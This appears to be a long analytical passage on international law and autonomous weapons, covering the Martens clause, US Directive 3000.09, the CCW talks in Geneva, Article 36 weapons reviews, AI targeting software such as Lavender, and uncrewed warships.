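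Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons whether or not any person committed a crime. States are already responsible when their forces violate the law of armed conflict, but a genuine accident may not break that law. A treaty could require states to compensate victims in those cases too, but it would not satisfy critics who think someone should face punishment.

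### The Martens clause

The Martens clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that no treaty covers.

Human Rights Watch holds that autonomous weapons are such a case, since no treaty specifically addresses them, and that killing by machine offends both humanity and public conscience. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the clause is a fallback for cases existing law does not cover. They think it adds little here because treaties and custom already regulate every attack.

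In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, which helps those who invoke it against autonomous weapons. But the court did not hold that the clause by itself outlawed nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to argue that it outlaws autonomous ones.

Public conscience is also difficult to measure. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, about six in ten people opposed lethal autonomous weapons. But Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, found in a 2016 study that Americans became more willing to accept them when told the weapons would protect US troops. A court could decide whether the clause has independent force, but states are more likely to make the question moot by adopting specific rules, or by deploying the weapons so widely that the appeal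 to conscience no longer carries weight.

### Whether a ban can work

Anderson and colleagues argue that no clear line separates supervised from independent weapons. This argument is strongest against a ban on autonomy itself. The ICRC's proposal avoids part of the problem by drawing the line at weapons that target people. That line would still be easy to cross in practice, because an army could update the software of a drone that recognizes trucks to recognize people too.

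Software also complicates the definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argue that the system that assigns targets to many drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without a person. They want US forces to adopt autonomy faster, so they are not arguing for a ban. But if they are right that this system will make the decision to attack, a treaty that covers only the drones would not cover the system making that decision.

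Inspectors could not tell from a drone's exterior whether a person had approved its attacks. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two members of Sharkey's campaign group, suggested that an army keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's order and the sensor data, and lodge a digital fingerprint of the record at once. If someone later alleged a violation, inspectors could ask for the record and check whether anyone had altered it. The method would not reveal an attack that the army never recorded.

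States have sometimes banned weapons without inspections, with mixed results. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held reasonably well, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for years after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. A trial in which inspectors tried to tell genuine records from staged ones would show more about autonomous weapons than either precedent.

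### What the United States requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which sets US policy, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This standard does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

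This is close to the position of Schmitt and Thurnher, who also allow people to exercise their judgment before launch. But the directive adds safeguards that they did not claim the law requires. It is also only a policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or other states.

The department's 2023 revision of the directive changed little. An official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. A larger change may follow, because on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year thereafter. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. It is not confirmed that the department has issued the new text.

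A defense official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities. This suggests a stricter rule than the directive contains, since the directive defines autonomous weapons to include systems that attack without further human intervention.

Congress may make the standard more exact. A Senate panel approved rules in 2026 that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop the weapon, and keep records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Read strictly, the intervention requirement would rule out a drone that hunts for targets after losing its radio link, the situation in which Schmitt and Thurnher expected armies to want autonomy. The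 records would resemble those Gubrud and Altmann wanted for inspectors.

### The talks in Geneva

In 2019 the states in the CCW talks endorsed eleven guiding principles. Two of them are that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. These principles are consistent with the center's position, but most critics accept them too.

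US allies share much of the American position, though not its wording. Britain, for example, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea proposed draft articles at the CCW. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and list limits on targets, duration and area as ways to control the others. The prohibition largely restates existing law, as Schmitt and Thurnher would want. The limits resemble the ICRC's but omit its proposed ban on targeting people.

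Support for a treaty has grown. In 2019, Klare counted about two dozen states that wanted a protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, and named Russia, Britain and the United States as notable states blocking it. In late 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. Russia voted against, and many of the 166 states in favor have not endorsed a ban.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, but they did not succeed. On November 21 the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The Science Diplomat reported the same month that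 the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the talks will continue with a new deadline but the step forward is small. In November 2023 the CCW's members had already told their expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, preferably by the end of 2025, and to report to the 2026 conference. The CCW also works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can still block a treaty. Advocacy groups blame Russia for most of the obstruction, according to ABC News.

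### The evidence on influence

The Stockton Center's position is similar to the US government's, and some of the center's people have worked on both. That does not show that the center's scholarship shaped government policy.

The timing suggests that the Center's scholarship had little influence on the original directive, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to November 21, 2012. Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch and *Out of the Loop* both appeared in 2013. Thurnher had published an article on autonomous targeting in a military journal shortly before the directive, but the Pentagon had already been drafting the directive for some time. *Losing Humanity* appeared only two days before the directive, so it cannot have had much effect on the text either.

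The citations show that the government influenced the scholars. Schmitt and Thurnher take their definition of an autonomous weapon from the directive. They also cite Pentagon talking points, "on file with author", for their statement that the United States had no fully autonomous weapons in service. They evidently had access to official material, but that does not show whether officials used their work. Official papers that relied on *Out of the Loop* for a disputed point would be better evidence that it influenced later policy.

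The best evidence of the center's influence on government policy is that one of its members, John Cherry, served on the US delegation to the CCW talks, which gave him a chance to affect what the United States said there. But delegates speak on instructions from their government, so Washington could equally have picked him because he already agreed with it. The two people best known for work on the directive came from outside the center. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and Horowitz, the political scientist who studied public opinion, had the task of updating it in 2022.

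Critics have a stronger claim to have influenced the agenda. A coalition that included Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and Heyns presented his report the following month. That November, the CCW's members agreed to hold their first talks on the subject. The timing suggests that critics influenced the decision, since governments had shown little interest in a joint discussion before the campaign began. Critics have had much less effect on the policies of the states that build the weapons.

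## Weapons reviews, targeting software and autonomous ships

While states in Geneva discuss new rules, armed forces have to apply the existing ones to the systems they already buy. Much of the newer writing in the center's journal is about how to do this, and most of it comes from outside authors. They find the rules hardest to apply to weapons whose software changes after lawyers approve them, programs that propose targets but do not fire, and warships with nobody on board.

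### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 requires the parties to Additional Protocol I to determine whether using a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state begins to study the weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. A state that buys a weapon must also review it and may not simply trust the manufacturer or another government.

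Russell Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading who also wrote the introduction to volume 107, sets out the steps of a weapons review. The reviewer first asks whether any rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, the reviewer applies the general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. At both steps the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, because no weapon could pass if the reviewer had to rule out every possible misuse.

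Proportionality seldom decides a review, because it depends on facts the reviewer does not have. A lawyer who approves a missile cannot know who will be living next to its target in three years, so the commander has to judge proportionality on the day of the attack. The reviewer can still attach conditions that make that judgment easier. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works.

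The United States also reviews its weapons, but as a matter of policy, and it has told other states that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel, which is also outside the protocol, calls reviews the best way to make sure that its weapons are lawful, but does not accept a duty to conduct them. The ICRC derives a duty from the obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he does not think it requires the earlier reviews that Article 36 requires during study and development.

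Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, although more than 170 have joined the protocol. States also tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. Government lawyers do sometimes meet to compare methods. In a 2017 article in the center's journal, James Farrant and Christopher Ford described one such meeting, a British forum on reviewing autonomous weapons.

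### Software that changes after approval

A reviewer can rely on ordinary shells to behave as they did in tests, but has less assurance with AI. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network classifies an object as it does, so a system that performs well in tests may not do so in places that differ from its training data. An enemy can also exploit the software's weaknesses. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport.

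Even a perfect test score is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent would get through 300 independent trials without a mistake about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes that the battlefield resembles the test range. A program that recognizes military trucks in open country may do much worse in a city where civilians drive the same model.

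Lawyers disagree about when a software change should require a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, such as modifying a program that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review. He rejects the view that reviews must continue throughout a system's life, but Australia's defense department plans to review autonomous weapons from their inception through their time in service.

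The two approaches may differ little in practice. A developer who retrains a target-recognition program usually cannot tell whether the change is material until someone tests the program again. Both approaches therefore require new tests after each update, and they differ mainly over when a lawyer must review the results. A system that keeps learning during a mission is a harder case, because nobody can test the new version before it acts. An army could avoid this problem by allowing the software to change only between missions.

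In *AI Warfare and the Law*, Boothby asks what AI must be able to do to satisfy the law, and what the law requires of those who create a weapon, bring it into service and use it. Slides on the book from ISMLLW (2025), a society for military law, list legal review, acquisition and passing information to users among the relevant tasks, and add that the duties are "not just" for commanders and operators. This is a useful correction because the debate usually starts at the moment of launch, but earlier work also affects safety. For example, a reviewer's warning about bad weather can protect people only if it reaches the unit that operates the vehicle.

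### Software that may not be a weapon

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan adopts a definition of means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes software that picks out targets, even if a person makes the final decision, but not navigation software for a military aircraft.

Buchan applies the test to three systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Gospel combines data to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and Where's Daddy? tracks such people to their homes. He concludes that all three are means of warfare and need a review.

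The United States conducts legal reviews only of "weapons or weapon systems", so the same software could escape review there. Whether it does depends largely on how closely the software is tied to the weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome, which detects rockets, predicts where they will land and intercepts them, as a single weapon system because the chain from detection to firing is unbroken. A program that sends a list of buildings to an analyst, who passes it to a separate planning staff, is much easier to classify as an office tool, even though a mistake in the list could kill as many people as a fault in a missile.

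### Where software enters the targeting cycle

US forces plan most strikes through the six-phase joint targeting cycle, and NATO uses a similar one. Planners might, for example, want to stop an enemy from building drones in a town.

1. The commander sets the aims and limits of the campaign, for example to halve drone production without cutting the town's electricity. Software can model how the loss of one supplier would affect the others. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians already applies.
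2. Analysts find and check possible targets. A program can search images, intercepted calls and old reports, and propose a garage that no analyst had noticed. The law requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the garage is a military objective.
3. Planners choose a weapon and estimate its effects. Software can calculate the blast and the number of people likely to be nearby. The planners have to choose the means that will do least harm to civilians, and their estimate supplies one side of the proportionality test.
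4. The commander approves targets and assigns forces, perhaps from a list that software has ranked. Here the commander has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the law requires the one that endangers civilians least.
5. A unit plans and carries out the strike. The usual sequence is to find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, as the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* notes. Software can follow a vehicle or alert the crew when people arrive. The unit has to cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the expected harm becomes excessive.
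6. Analysts assess the damage, with software that compares images from before and after. What they learn about civilian deaths should correct the estimates for the next strike.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025, volume 107), Dorsey and Bo, academics in the Netherlands, challenge the assumption that decision-support software merely assists people. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that software now has a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They conclude that this could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They want regulators, armed forces and engineers to give these systems the attention that autonomous weapons already receive.

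They are concerned about the combined effect of speed, software errors and the human tendency to trust a computer's answer. For example, if ten analysts each work eight hours and divide 100 proposed targets between them, they have 48 minutes for each target. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 and the staff stays the same, they have less than five minutes. The analysts are still part of the process, but they can no longer check each target as thoroughly.

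The Israeli evidence is disputed. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender, although they knew the software was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check each target independently. Even if accurate, the report does not show how many mistakes the same officers would have made without the software.

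The same questions now arise about US forces. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites media reports that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, was key to the fast pace of strikes in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recounts that US forces bombed a school in Minab on February 28, killing at least 157 people, including 120 children. As of mid-July, the Defense Department had issued no official statement, so outsiders could not tell which phase of the targeting cycle failed or whether software contributed.

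### Whether a person must make the judgment

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about human judgment in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He goes clause by clause through Article 57 of the protocol, which contains the duty to take precautions, and finds that it prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He thinks the law should demand the best application possible, whoever or whatever carries it out. This goes further than Schmitt and Thurnher, who left people to make the subjective judgments before launch.

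Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof in which a fighter pilot attacks through thick cloud and never sees the target. Analysts chose it, a lawyer reviewed it, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot has to trust all of them. Jensen infers that human control was already spread across many people and machines before autonomous weapons arrived.

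Jensen uses the same point to deny that autonomy leaves an accountability gap. At the conference that drafted Article 57, Switzerland and others objected that the words "those who plan or decide" could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations preferred a single rule that covered every level. Jensen reads the rule to include commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop and approve the weapon.

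The pilot example is a good answer to the view that the person who releases the weapon must make every judgment, but it is less helpful against Dorsey and Bo. In Ekelhof's case, several people examined the target before takeoff. Dorsey and Bo fear that software will make that earlier examination superficial, so the pilot would be relying on a check that nobody had done properly.

The Lieber Institute's essay *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* directly contradicts Jensen. It holds that the duties to make these judgments apply to humans and "cannot be delegated to machines". Article 57 does not settle the matter. It places the duties on people, as the essay stresses, but does not state how far they may rely on instruments to carry out those duties, as people routinely do.

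Jensen finds no insurmountable legal obstacle to autonomous weapons, provided that states review them rigorously, with follow-up reviews for systems that learn. But reviewers normally leave proportionality to the commander. If the weapon itself must weigh civilian lives against military advantage, somebody has to test how well it does so, and no state has published an accepted test. By Jensen's standard, then, an autonomous weapon that makes proportionality judgments is not ready for approval, although one that attacks radars in an empty area might be.

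Tsvetelina van Benthem's article in volume 107 of International Law Studies examines military AI and uncertainty. AI can reduce uncertainty in war, for instance by recognizing a vehicle in a blurred image, but it also adds new kinds, such as doubt about whether the program is reliable. She finds that the law requires armed forces to take steps to clear up uncertainty and, in some conditions, to refrain from attacking.

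In the garage example, then, planners should not rely on the program's high score alone. If a drone could watch the building for an hour at little risk, they should send it. If serious doubt remains afterward, they should not strike. Jensen could accept this procedure and let a machine follow it. Dorsey and Bo would ask whether people working at the software's pace would ever wait the hour.

### When an uncrewed vessel is a warship

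Wars at sea are mainly fights between ships and aircraft, so autonomous weapons there less often have to tell one person from another. The law of naval warfare raises a different problem, because only warships may attack enemy vessels, stop and search merchant ships, or enforce a blockade. Lawyers call these powers belligerent rights. Privateers, private ships that fought under a state's license, also had these rights until states agreed to abolish privateering in 1856.

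The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's marks, and is under the command of a commissioned officer whose name is on an official list. It must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed vessel can carry the right marks, but whether it can have a commander and a crew is disputed.

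Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, note that a plain reading of the definition seems to exclude such vessels. They add that its drafters did not intend to exclude them, because nobody had imagined a warship without people when states agreed on the original wording in 1907. They take no side and expect state practice to settle the question.

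In a 2024 essay, the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, Heintschel von Heinegg argues that the definition of a warship was meant to keep undisciplined private fighters from waging war. He writes that military discipline is what matters, not whether anyone is on board. The US Navy's official handbook has taken a similar position since 2022, accepting that an officer and crew may control a warship remotely. Cynthia Parmley and Pedrozo, both then at the center, explain this in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The head of the Navy can designate remotely controlled vessels as warships.

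The center published the first edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* in 2023 and the second in 2025. Kraska, Pedrozo, Heintschel von Heinegg, Letts and Farrant helped write the first. The manual is meant to restate existing law, and it recognizes that states may commission uncrewed warships. According to Kraska's summary, *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the second edition adds that even a vessel that operates "independently of human decision-making" may have its commander and crew on another ship or ashore.

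That is unconvincing for a fully autonomous vessel. Sailors who steer a ship by satellite link are recognizably its crew, but the word fits much less well when they have no part in decisions about what the ship does. Other experts also dispute that the law is settled. Heintschel von Heinegg reports that, within the group updating the older San Remo Manual, there was "considerable opposition" to treating certain uncrewed systems as warships. He and several colleagues left to write the Newport Manual, though he says they did so because the group was slow and limited changes to the rules. The Newport Manual is therefore good evidence of one serious view, but not of general agreement.

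The label also matters in peacetime. Ships have a right of innocent passage through other states' coastal waters, but torpedoes and mines do not. Nasu and Letts warn that a coastal state might seize an armed uncrewed vessel or treat its passage as inherently threatening. Some states already demand notice before any foreign warship passes, and a broad claim for uncrewed vessels could encourage more states to do so. The United States would have a lot to lose because its navy depends on free passage around the world.

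Some armed sea drones do not need warship status. The second edition of the Newport Manual classifies the explosive, expendable boats that Russia and Ukraine steer into their targets as weapons. This makes sense, because a state may fire a missile from its coast without calling the missile a warship. Ukraine's Magura drones are harder to classify. According to *From technology to law*, they have also shot down a Russian helicopter and a fighter jet. A boat that fires missiles and could return to port looks more like a small warship than a torpedo.

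### Stopping a merchant ship

Suppose a state at war sends an armed uncrewed vessel to patrol the high seas. An officer and six sailors control it from a base ashore. The vessel meets a neutral freighter that they suspect of carrying missile parts to the enemy, and they order the freighter to stop.

The freighter's captain has to obey the order if the vessel is a warship, but may sail on if it is not, because the order then has no legal force. The two governments may well disagree about whether it is a warship, and the captain has only a few minutes to decide which is right.

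An uncrewed vessel that stops a freighter has nobody on board to send across to inspect the cargo. Nasu and Letts think that such practical difficulties may prevent uncrewed vessels from qualifying or operating as warships. There are ways around the problem, though they bring people back into the operation. A crewed ship nearby could send a boarding party by helicopter, and the San Remo Manual allows a warship to divert a merchant ship to a suitable port when a search at sea is impossible or unsafe.

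The San Remo Manual permits the sailors to attack the freighter only if, after a warning, it intentionally and clearly refuses to stop. A freighter that does not stop may have a failed engine or a broken radio, and sailors watching through a camera could look for signs of either. If the enemy is jamming the link, the vessel's software would have to determine whether the freighter's captain intends to defy the warning or the ship has had a breakdown. Heintschel von Heinegg ends his own article in volume 107, on AI in naval operations, by calling for thorough training of both the models and their operators, and for operators to take part at every stage of development.

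An attack would also leave the freighter's crew in the water. Navies must take all possible measures to rescue shipwrecked people, and a small vessel without a deck crew can do little except report the survivors' position. Submarines raised a similar problem a century ago. A 1936 agreement forbade them to sink a merchant ship before bringing its crew to safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. In the Second World War, submarines on both sides widely broke that rule, partly because they had no room for survivors and were in danger on the surface.
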